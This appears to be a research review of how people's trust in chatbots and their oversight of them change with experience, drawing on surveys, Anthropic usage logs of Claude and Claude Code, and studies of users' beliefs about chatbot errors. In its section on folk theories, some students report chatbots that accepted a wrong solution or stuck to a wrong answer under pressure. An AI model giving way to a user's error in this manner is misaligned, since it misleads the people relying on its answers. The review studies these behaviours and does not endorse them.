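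People's confidence in a chatbot's privacy can also change separately from their trust in its answers. In the small surveys by Hümmer and colleagues, ratings of how safely AI handled data fell from 5.9 to 4.9 while ratings of its reliability rose. Someone whose views changed this way could reasonably trust a chatbot's answers more while sharing less information with it.

Even questions about disclosure can give opposite results. After five days of relationship advice, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study agreed more strongly, by 0.74 points on average, that it was acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. That question was about people in general, and a participant might think it fine for others to confide in a chatbot but prefer not to do so themselves.

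The stakes may explain some of the reluctance to use AI for decisions that affect other people. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports two surveys, taken before and after chatbots became popular, about scenarios such as medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. Far fewer people in the second survey wanted AI to make the decision with a human only able to intervene, except in hiring, where the share rose from 17.7% to 20.1%. These answers concern who should have authority, so someone could oppose letting AI decide while believing that it is usually right.

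### Closeness as a source of trust

Feeling close to a chatbot could raise users' trust without helping them tell which answers are right. A chatbot may use the same friendly tone for a correct drug dose and an incorrect one. If the closeness grew out of advice that worked, it may be weak evidence of the chatbot's overall reliability, but it doesn't change from one answer to the next, so it can't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. A company can also make a chatbot warmer without making it more accurate.

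Closeness and perceived competence rose at almost the same rate in the five-day experiment, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The three chatbots produced similar levels of closeness, so there was no closer group to compare with a more distant one. Other research gives mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, describes several experiments in which humanlike features affected trust only under certain conditions or not at all. But in one study it covers, warmth produced more trust than competence did when the chatbot was humanlike.

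The first wave of the IWM panel also suggests that an AI's manner affects how willing people are to delegate to it. Luther and Kimmerle found that people who saw AI as more humanlike and more trustworthy were more willing to delegate writing to it, while seeing it as intelligent made no reliable difference. But the analysis accounted for trustworthiness at the same time, so intelligence could still matter by making AI seem more trustworthy.

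Differences between people don't necessarily show how one person changes over time. Klein and Utz found in *Tool or Social Actor* that users who felt more of a social presence in their AI, enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent also found it more credible. But when they followed individuals over four surveys, two months apart, they found no support for the same chain of effects within a person. Perhaps people who generally like AI rate it highly on everything. The gap between surveys may also have been too long to detect an effect that appears within days.

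Over months of use, participants in the panel increasingly described AI as a tool, although Luther and Sarigül had expected more of them to see it as a social actor. This makes it less likely that the average user's trust grows steadily through companionship, but it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every evening.

Trust measures can hide the difference between liking a chatbot and expecting it to be right. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a trust questionnaire on 1,000 Americans and separated closeness from reliance. One statement in the questionnaire is about feeling dismay if conversations with a language model suddenly stopped. A user's total score on such a questionnaire may rise because they have grown more attached to the chatbot, even if they expect as many errors as before. Some studies of closeness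 leave out accuracy. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 students through ten daily conversations with an AI and regularly measured familiarity, willingness to disclose, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment.

Feeling close to a chatbot may also affect what people later ask it. In a panel study of an earlier AI assistant, *A tool or a social being* (2024), people who used the assistant more socially later used it more for practical tasks. Practical use reduced later social use, because people disclosed less about themselves. If the first pattern also holds for current chatbots, some users will start asking factual questions of a chatbot they already like, and their expectations will come from conversations in which they had little chance to catch its errors.

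## What usage logs show about experienced users

Diaries and panel surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report, whereas usage logs also cover people who would never answer a survey. The most detailed log evidence on tenure comes from Anthropic, which has compared new and long-standing users of its chatbot, Claude, and of Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. OpenAI and Microsoft do not seem to have published comparable figures on how users' oversight changes with tenure.

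### How conversations become numbers

Anthropic takes some measures directly from its records. It measures tenure by time since sign-up for the chatbot and by number of sessions for Claude Code, and the two measures can rank the same person differently. Claude Code also records whether a user has turned off approval requests and when they interrupt it.

Someone has to read a conversation to find out whether it succeeded or whether the user questioned an answer. Anthropic has Claude do this, partly to protect users' privacy. In Anthropic's tool, originally called Clio, a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

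Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Three outside research groups that used the tool in spring 2026 first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in Claude's logs, because WildChat contains more casual and creative chat. Public datasets are therefore easier to check but less like the use that researchers want to study.

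Anthropic's reports on Claude measure success by Claude's own judgment of whether it completed the task. To test this, Anthropic compared Claude's judgments with a researcher's on a small set of conversations from users who had sent feedback. Claude's judgments matched the researcher's better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a complicated one. Anthropic is confident that its measures point in the right direction but warns against treating any of them as exact.

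If Claude made mistakes at the same rate for every group, differences between groups would mostly look smaller than they are, but mistakes that are more common for one group can create a difference where none exists. Suppose new and experienced users both get what they need in 70% of conversations, and Claude wrongly counts 30% of each group's failures as successes. If it recognises 90% of new users' successes but 95% of experienced users', perhaps because experienced users say more clearly when something has worked, the measured success rates will be 72% and 75.5%.

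A conversation can be counted as a success even when Claude's answer is false. The user may thank Claude and leave, and a model that made the error may repeat it when judging the conversation. So a success rate based on transcripts doesn't provide the accuracy figure needed to measure calibration.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users let it run without asking at all (full auto-approval) and how often they interrupted it. A turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically lasts about 45 seconds.

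| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have a better sense of when it needs help. A less favourable reading is that people tire of reviewing each action, stop, and interrupt only when a problem is obvious.

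Experienced users who turn on auto-approval may not have given up much careful review, since Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. But the rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of close monitoring than it seems, because users on auto-approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can just refuse it. The figures in the table would be almost exactly the same if all users, regardless of experience, interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in auto-approved ones. A gap that large may be unrealistic, but even a smaller one would explain part of the rise without anyone becoming more watchful.

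Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had enough help to continue alone. These figures combine all users, so they don't show whether experienced users interrupt more to correct mistakes or out of impatience. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

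The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still interrupted only about 9% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often Claude made serious mistakes. If it made one in 4% of turns, users could have stopped every one. If it made one in 20%, they missed more than half while Claude was working, though they may have found some afterwards.

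The most experienced users in this study are an unusual group. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred auto-approval from the start. If a tenth of new users auto-approve in 40% of their sessions and the rest in about 18%, the average is about 20%. If only that tenth kept using the product, the average would rise to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

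Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust". In this report's terms, the logs show greater reliance. A programmer who expects as many mistakes as before may still turn on auto-approval because the project is backed up and any damage would be easy to undo. Anthropic also notes that some users may simply have changed the default setting once they knew the product.

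Measuring only full auto-approval also misses users who let some commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let certain commands run without asking. In August, Anthropic began making a different system the default on its individual and team plans, one that uses an automated check to block dangerous actions instead of asking the user about each one. In logs since then, a session without manual approval is no longer evidence that the user chose to give it up.

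Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the success ratings are right, staff probably intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes.

### Less questioning of finished work

Claude Code's logs show when people stop the agent but not how carefully they judge what it produces. In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of careful judgment in 9,830 chatbot conversations from one week in January 2026. The researchers associate 24 behaviours with using AI well. Claude checked every conversation for the 11 that it could look for in the text and marked each as present or absent.

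In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table shows how users' behaviour in these conversations differed from the rest.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
| Building on earlier answers | +9.7 points |
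| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, given 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others. They are also somewhat surprising, because users who built on earlier answers were generally 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times as likely to identify missing context. Artifact conversations had more building on earlier answers but less questioning. Conversation length probably explains some of the general link between these behaviours, since a longer conversation has more room for every behaviour on the list.

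People may ask fewer questions about artifacts because finished work looks correct. That would fit the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise confidence. But Anthropic offers two other explanations. Artifacts may more often involve work with few facts to check, such as designing a web page. Users may also check artifacts outside the conversation, by testing a program or showing a draft to a colleague.

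Usage logs miss checks made outside the chat, and counting those checks could easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose a new user checks 30 of 100 answers, 20 by asking Claude whether it is sure and 10 by consulting another source. A year later, the user has learned that asking Claude again is a poor test, and checks 5 of 100 answers in the chat and 25 elsewhere. The logs would show checking down by three-quarters, even though the user checks as many answers as before and does it better.

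The index doesn't separate new users from experienced ones, and Anthropic presents it as a baseline for later comparisons by experience. For now, it can only suggest how experience might matter. If people ask for more finished documents and programs as they get used to a chatbot, they could visibly check less overall even if their habits for each kind of task stay the same.

### Higher success among long-standing users

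The best evidence that experienced users get better results is Anthropic's March 2026 study of sign-up dates. In a sample of conversations from one week in February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 10% higher than everyone else.

That is a relative difference. AIGazine's *Claude AI usage shifts* gives the underlying rates as 73.1% and 66.7%, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. Anthropic's statistical analysis starts from a slightly smaller gap and then makes the comparison stricter.

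| Conversations compared | Extra success of users with six months or more |
|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 points |
| Same task and type of request | about 3 points |
| Also same model, purpose and country | about 4 points |

The second row compares new and long-standing users within narrow categories of task, such as requests to value a particular company. If long-standing users did better only because they brought easier work, the gap should disappear within these categories. It shrinks but remains, so the choice of task explains some of the difference but probably not all.

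The remaining 3 or 4 points could come from practice. Long-standing users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several messages and less likely to hand over a task with little further input. In Claude Code, experienced users did almost the opposite and gave the agent more freedom. Both groups could be adapting sensibly to the product they use. A programmer can run the result and see whether it works, whereas someone drafting a difficult letter may need several attempts to explain what they want.

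But the analysis doesn't follow anyone from their first month to their sixth. It also misses users who quit, and early users may have been more technical from the start. Anthropic says its controls rule out only simple versions of these problems, and it expects to distinguish them from learning more clearly as it collects more data.

Researchers could estimate the effect of practice by tracking a group of accounts from sign-up and comparing each person's later success with their own earlier success, leaving out the first months of anyone who later quit. Because the models would improve over the same period, researchers would also need to measure how much newcomers' starting success rate had risen. If the original users improved by 8 points over six months and newcomers' starting rate rose by 6, only the remaining 2 points could be attributed to practice.

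Even a clear gain from practice would not show that users had become better calibrated, because they could learn to write better prompts without learning anything about which answers to doubt. Suppose newcomers expect to succeed with Claude 75% of the time but actually succeed 67% of the time, so they are 8 points overconfident. Six months later, they succeed 73% of the time but expect to succeed 85% of the time, so their overconfidence has grown to 12 points.

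### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Long-standing users may also do better because they know more about what they are asking. They used Claude more for work than newcomers did, and their prompts required more years of education to understand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much such knowledge might matter, drawing on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

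Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating does not depend on how long someone has used Claude Code. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must apply to the month's accounts can count as an expert on their first day using it. A senior engineer with hundreds of sessions counts as a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language.

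A session counted as a "verified success" only if Claude judged it favourably and there was at least one firm piece of evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task or explicit confirmation from the user. The rates in the table are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
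|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit came from some knowledge of the subject, since experts did only a little better than intermediate users. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without a working result or a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. The user's profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

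The link between expertise and verified success is partly built into the measures. Suppose two people get the same correct program. One asks Claude to run tests on it, which makes the user look more expert and also supplies the evidence of success. The other tests it outside the session, and so looks less expert and less successful. This probably can't explain why novices abandoned so many more sessions, but it could inflate the gap in verified success. A session that goes badly could also make its user look like a novice, because Claude has more reason to correct them.

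If the link is real, subject knowledge may explain some of the advantage Anthropic found among long-standing chatbot users. The March analysis compared people doing similar tasks, but two people can ask for the same financial analysis and differ greatly in what they know about finance. The expertise report can't show how much tenure adds, because it rates users' knowledge of each task, not how long they have used the tool. Its sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it provides little evidence of how anyone changed.

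Researchers could separate the effects of tenure and expertise by sorting sessions by both. If novices with 500 sessions succeeded no more often than novices with five, practice with the tool would have added little. Sarkar (2025), an outside study that Anthropic cites, doesn't provide this comparison either. It found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, but this seems to refer to programming experience. Experts might accept more code because they give better instructions, recognise good code quickly, or check less.

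Experts also delegated more. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. People who know a subject well can presumably spot mistakes in it more easily, so they may have good reason to let the agent do more before they check its work. A novice who began delegating as much after months of use would be taking a larger risk, but the two might look much the same in a log of approvals and interruptions.

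### Linking logs to what users believe

Usage logs don't record what users expected, so Anthropic has begun to combine them with surveys. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 recent sessions per person. Respondents estimated, among other things, what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own.

People who more often gave Claude whole tasks, with little input of their own, thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by watching Claude succeed or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may have delegated more because they already believed it. People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that share to be about 10 points lower than people in their first year did, perhaps because their jobs depend more on judgment and personal relationships.

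Both groups could be right, because an experienced manager and a new data clerk are each judging how much of their own job AI can do. The question also doesn't measure calibration, since someone may believe that AI could do 70% of their tasks and still expect one in five answers to contain a mistake.

Anthropic could use the same method to test calibration much more directly by also asking users how often they expect Claude to be right and having independent experts score a sample of the answers those users received. The experts would need users' permission to read the conversations, and users who agreed might use Claude differently from those who refused.

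Anthropic chose the questions in its own reports, used its own model to judge the answers, and benefits if experienced users seem competent and delegation seems safe. The reports discuss many of their weaknesses, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check the ratings.

The three outside groups that used Anthropic's tool in spring 2026 had more independence than most researchers who depend on a company's data. Their agreements let Anthropic review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that might help people misuse Claude. The groups still relied on Claude to classify the conversations. One group, METR, found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take were correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of developers.

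Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved delegating work that affected other people or would be hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. This involvement gives people a chance to notice errors, but they can adapt an answer without checking it. For example, someone can reword a paragraph about tax law, adjust its tone for a client and leave the wrong filing date in place.

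## What regular users believe about where chatbots fail

Regular chatbot users form folk theories about where the chatbot goes wrong, such as "never ask it for references" or "it's fine for summaries", and use them to choose which answers to check. Usage logs don't record these theories, so researchers have to ask users or watch them work.

### Theories about social media feeds

Folk theories of software became a research subject because of Facebook. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) reported that users often did not know an algorithm was selecting the posts they saw. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* followed with interviews of 40 Facebook users, who together offered ten theories of how the posts were selected. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds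 from 3,375 people.

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) examined where people's theories about their feeds come from. The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, who also arranged cards to show what they thought determined who saw their posts. Most (89%) drew on what they had noticed on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or the media. About 61% readily changed their theories when they saw new cards. Another 29% defended theirs and tended to rely on their own observations.

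One student noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, concluded that hashtags decide who sees a post, and got more attention after using them. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it serves the user's purpose, whether or not it is correct. The student could test it quickly by counting reactions. A theory about which of a chatbot's answers are wrong is harder to test, because the user has to find the right answer first.

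### What users expect to go wrong

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults, conducted in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Twenty-one per cent thought it often gets facts wrong, while 30% thought it never makes typos or grammatical errors.

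Smaller studies recorded more specific beliefs about which topics and tasks chatbots handle well or badly. Users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) expected ChatGPT to fail on highly specific or technical subjects and on creative tasks, but to do well on simple, logical prompts. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed that language models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, but only 54% agreed that the models could accurately check a student's work for mistakes.

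In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed sixteen academic researchers thinking aloud while each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot. The participants did not know that the study was about checking the chatbot's output. Those who had a chatbot summarise papers they had not read often accepted the summaries as they stood, partly because they considered chatbots good at summarising.

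Users also look for warning signs in the answer itself. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* collected such signs from 63 computer engineering students in autumn 2025. The students became suspicious when an answer was illogical, unexpected, too general or too long, or when it had too few sources. One thought chatbots add extra information to make a falsehood believable. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 58% of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. Some of the academic researchers distrusted a summary when its wording didn't sound like the paper's authors.

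Users often turn to the chatbot itself to deal with its errors. Just under half of the engineering students' comments about spotting errors described a check. Of these, 70% involved an outside source, such as a textbook, or a test, such as running the code. The other 30% involved asking the same chatbot the question again, asking it for a source or asking how confident it was. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. Thirty-two described rewording their prompts until they got a better answer, 31 checked answers outside the chatbot, and 12 compared one chatbot with another.

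All these studies captured beliefs that people could put into words. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) instead inferred beliefs from what people typed when they asked for help with code. Human reviewers found at least one likely misconception in 450 of 754 conversations (60%). But an automated filter had first picked out conversations that seemed likely to contain one, so the share among programmers' conversations in general is probably well below 60%.

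### How distrust of arithmetic went out of date

Rechecking a chatbot's sums was sensible in 2023. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux described earlier, the AI solved only 66% of school maths problems. Even much stronger models struggled with long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most models made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Gemini did much better when it could run code, although it sometimes failed to use the code or miscopied the result.

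By October 2026, the leading models made almost no arithmetic errors. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested them on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far longer than any in a household budget or tax return.

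Bie and colleagues asked only for the answer, while Mohsenvand let the models write out their working at length, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, someone who gives a leading chatbot an ordinary sum at the end of 2026 should expect a correct answer.

Chatbots' reputation for poor arithmetic has lasted longer than the weakness itself. In the same month as Mohsenvand's tests, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, described language models as "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic", while noting that models had also solved open research problems in mathematics. The five small models they tested got between 25% and 61% of short multiplications right without tools or room to write out the steps. They add that commercial chatbots have improved and often use tools for larger calculations. It is therefore still reasonable to distrust the arithmetic of a small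 model run on a laptop.

An outdated belief can make people check the wrong things. Suppose a user asks for 50 calculations and 50 references, and has time to check half of the answers. With an old model, 15 calculations and 10 references are wrong. If the user checks all the calculations and recognises every error, they find 15 of the 25. With a newer model, every calculation is right and 5 references are wrong, so a user who still checks only the calculations finds none of the errors.

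A chatbot can do a sum correctly and still answer the wrong question, so replacing the belief that "chatbots are bad at maths" with "chatbots are good at maths" would also mislead users. Mohsenvand built a small model and proved that its arithmetic was exact for numbers of any length. A version that had to turn word problems into calculations still chose the wrong calculation about 7% of the time. Users who no longer recheck a chatbot's addition therefore still have reason to check what it added.

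### Other beliefs compared with the evidence

The table compares eight common beliefs with measurements or direct observations.

| Belief | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are bad at arithmetic | Leading models got 94% to 99% of long sums and products right in October 2026 | Once true |
| Problems that people find easy are safe | GPT-3.5 did no better on easy school maths than on hard; the leading models of late 2026 failed only on the longest sums | False of GPT-3.5, true of sums now |
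| Wrong answers look as sure as right ones | GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums had the same form as its right ones | True |
| The length of an answer shows how good it is | Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong | False |
| A list of references shows that an answer is sound | Researchers met invented references and real ones that did not support the answer | False |
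| Better wording prevents errors | Several rewordings brought no significant gain on long sums | False for sums |
| Chatbots look up answers in a database | Most errors in long sums were slips in calculation | False |
| A changed answer is a warning | Two different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be right | True |

Users interpret the length of a chatbot's answer differently. The engineering students took too much detail as a sign of possible error, while participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment trusted longer answers more, even though they were no more accurate. The researchers varied the length deliberately, so their result doesn't rule out a link between length and errors in ordinary use.

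The evidence on references comes from the 16 sessions that Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed. One researcher reacted to a list of references with "I like the look of that". Another asked three times for sources and received invented ones in perfect academic format. Others followed links to missing or unrelated pages, or opened papers with promising titles that did not support the chatbot's claims. Most participants used GPT-4o, and newer models may invent fewer references, but a list of references is still weak evidence until someone opens them.

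The finding about wording applies to sums, where the request was already clear. Rewording can help when a request is ambiguous. One graduate student in Viana and colleagues' study wanted a recipe that used only ingredients they had at home, but the chatbot suggested extra groceries three times in a row. The student learned to write more specific prompts. People may then also reword their prompts to fix factual errors, even though unclear wording didn't cause them.

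The database theory can't explain how chatbots add large numbers. Bie and colleagues used random numbers of up to 100 digits, so no database could have held more than a tiny share of the possible sums. Yet the models got many of them right, and most of their errors were the kind people make on paper. Carrying a one wrongly or failing to line up the digits accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's. The theory is closer to the truth when a chatbot searches the web before answering, but even then the model writes the answer itself and can misreport what it found.

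When a user repeats a question, an unchanged answer is less informative than a changed one, because some errors may well recur each time. An error may recur if it comes from how the model processes text. GPT-5, for example, was more accurate on long sums when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three.

Whether a chatbot stands firm or apologizes when asked "are you sure?" is not much of a guide to whether its answer was right. Some of the engineering students described chatbots that stuck to a wrong answer under pressure, and others described chatbots that accepted a student's wrong solution. However, none of these studies counted how often a challenge turned a wrong answer into a right one.

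A second chatbot helps users catch errors only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first chatbot makes ten errors in 100 answers and the second repeats six of them. Comparing the two exposes four errors and makes the user more confident in the six shared ones. The three leading models Mohsenvand tested all failed on sums of the same lengths, which suggests that they share weaknesses, although they may have given different wrong answers.

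It is also unclear whether summaries deserve their good reputation. In sessions that Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed, one researcher noticed that a chatbot had merged two items in a paper's list and named the wrong version of GPT-4. An engineering student reported a summary with fake statistics. Nobody counted errors across many summaries, so these cases don't show how common such errors are. But the academic researchers were more likely to check summaries of papers they already knew, so the good reputation may depend partly on summaries that nobody compared with the original.

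### Failures, news and other users

A single bad experience can stop someone from using a chatbot for a task. One graduate student in Viana and colleagues' study stopped using chatbots to find research papers after getting fake ones, because picking out the fakes would have taken at least as long as searching. Twenty-two of the 36 students had similarly stopped using chatbots for particular tasks, while only one avoided them altogether. Another student remembered a chatbot's advice to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Such an error is easy to remember and retell, but it is weak evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong about frogs, and even weaker evidence of how often it is wrong about other subjects.

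People can also form beliefs about errors without using a chatbot. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, users were no more likely than non-users to say that generative AI often makes mistakes, once the analysis controlled for factors such as concern and familiarity. Non-users who believe this presumably got the idea from the news or other people. The odds of saying so were 2.6 times as high among people who described themselves as very familiar with the technology as among those who were unfamiliar, but familiarity can come from reading as well as use.

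Two respondents believed that chatbots repeat what is online, but they disagreed about whether to trust them because they had different opinions of the internet. One distrusted AI because it gets information from Reddit and other sites "where anyone can say anything". The other trusted it because it has "access to the entire internet".

Experience also affects how people explain a strange answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues in which heavy users and people with a computing background treated nonsense as an ordinary error and carried on. Novices were more likely to think the chatbot was acting on its own, which unsettled them. The experienced users' explanation is better, but it doesn't help them predict the next error.

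Even a correct explanation of why chatbots make mistakes may not help users much. A graduate student in Viana and colleagues' study described a chatbot as a mathematical framework that produces words based on probabilities. That is accurate, but it applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it gives users no reason to check one answer before another. The engineering students gave other causes for the mistakes, including poor training data, unclear prompts and programming bugs.

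Addition shows how specific a theory of chatbot errors would have to be to be useful. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were in carrying, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the digits. To predict GPT-5's errors, a user would have needed to know how it splits up numbers, and knowing this would not have let them predict Claude's. Users would need many such theories to cover law, cooking and travel, and would have to revise them whenever a company replaced the model. This would help explain why people in the experiments described earlier learned little from one answer about how a chatbot would do on a different question.

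### People who "always" check

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they verify selectively, and 11% said they never do. Yet some of those who said they always verify also described relying on chatbot summaries without question. They may not have thought a summary needed checking, particularly if they had supplied the text themselves.

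Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", though "always" often came with conditions. One person wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", then explained that they might not bother with a subject they knew well. This may be a sensible policy, but it depends on noticing when to be unsure. Another respondent checked at first, but grew more trusting and stopped after using AI for an extended period.

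Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed sessions that show how these exceptions arise. The participants described verification as central to academic work, and nine said they did not trust chatbots. But six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further, sometimes because the error didn't matter for the task. One researcher, who had received false quotations before, checked a quotation, found it in the paper, and then accepted the next two without checking them.

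Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. This can save time, because they will never use much of what they read. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, but half an hour of observation was too short to tell whether it did. By then, an unchecked claim may also have shaped what a participant read and thought about.

Distrust of the chatbot can also make other sources seem more reliable than they are. One researcher was using ConsensusGPT, a chatbot that finds academic papers through the search service Consensus. The chatbot described a paper as a study, but Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The researcher, who distrusted the chatbot, opened the link, believed the label, and discarded the paper because they did not want systematic reviews.

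## Whether frequent users judge answers better than newcomers

To test whether experience helps people judge chatbot answers, researchers have to know which answers were right and compare frequent users with infrequent ones. Few studies do both, and newcomers have become hard to find. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that only 1.5% of people who used a language model at least weekly had just started, while 55.5% had been using one for more than a year. At that rate, a researcher would have to screen about 6,700 weekly users to find 100 newcomers. Most researchers instead compare heavier users with lighter ones, or people who know more about AI with people who know less.

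### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each final answer, then estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, some people worked without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate. The journal version is titled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*.

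| Group | People | Right, out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with and without ChatGPT were both overconfident by about 18 or 19 percentage points, so ChatGPT raised scores without clearly making self-assessment worse. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found.

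These figures describe people's judgments of their own final answers. In the first study, participants also estimated, before and after the task, how many problems ChatGPT would solve alone. Their average estimate rose from 16.5 to 17.7, while ChatGPT averaged 13.65. The estimates vary too much for a scale that ends at 20, so some people must have entered impossible numbers. But the estimates of the 81 people who scored 14 or 16 have a plausible spread, and they rose from 16.4 to 17.8. This group's overconfidence in ChatGPT grew from about 14 percentage points to 21 in one session. The published procedure included no feedback on which answers were right, so the pessimistic account would predict this increase.

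Many participants gave themselves little chance to notice errors. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question. Participants in the first study averaged 2.4, so a minority must have sent many more.

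### When knowing more goes with overestimating more

Participants who used ChatGPT also rated their own AI literacy on three scales. The table shows how each scale correlated with overestimation and with discrimination (AUC). Correlations between about -0.13 and 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

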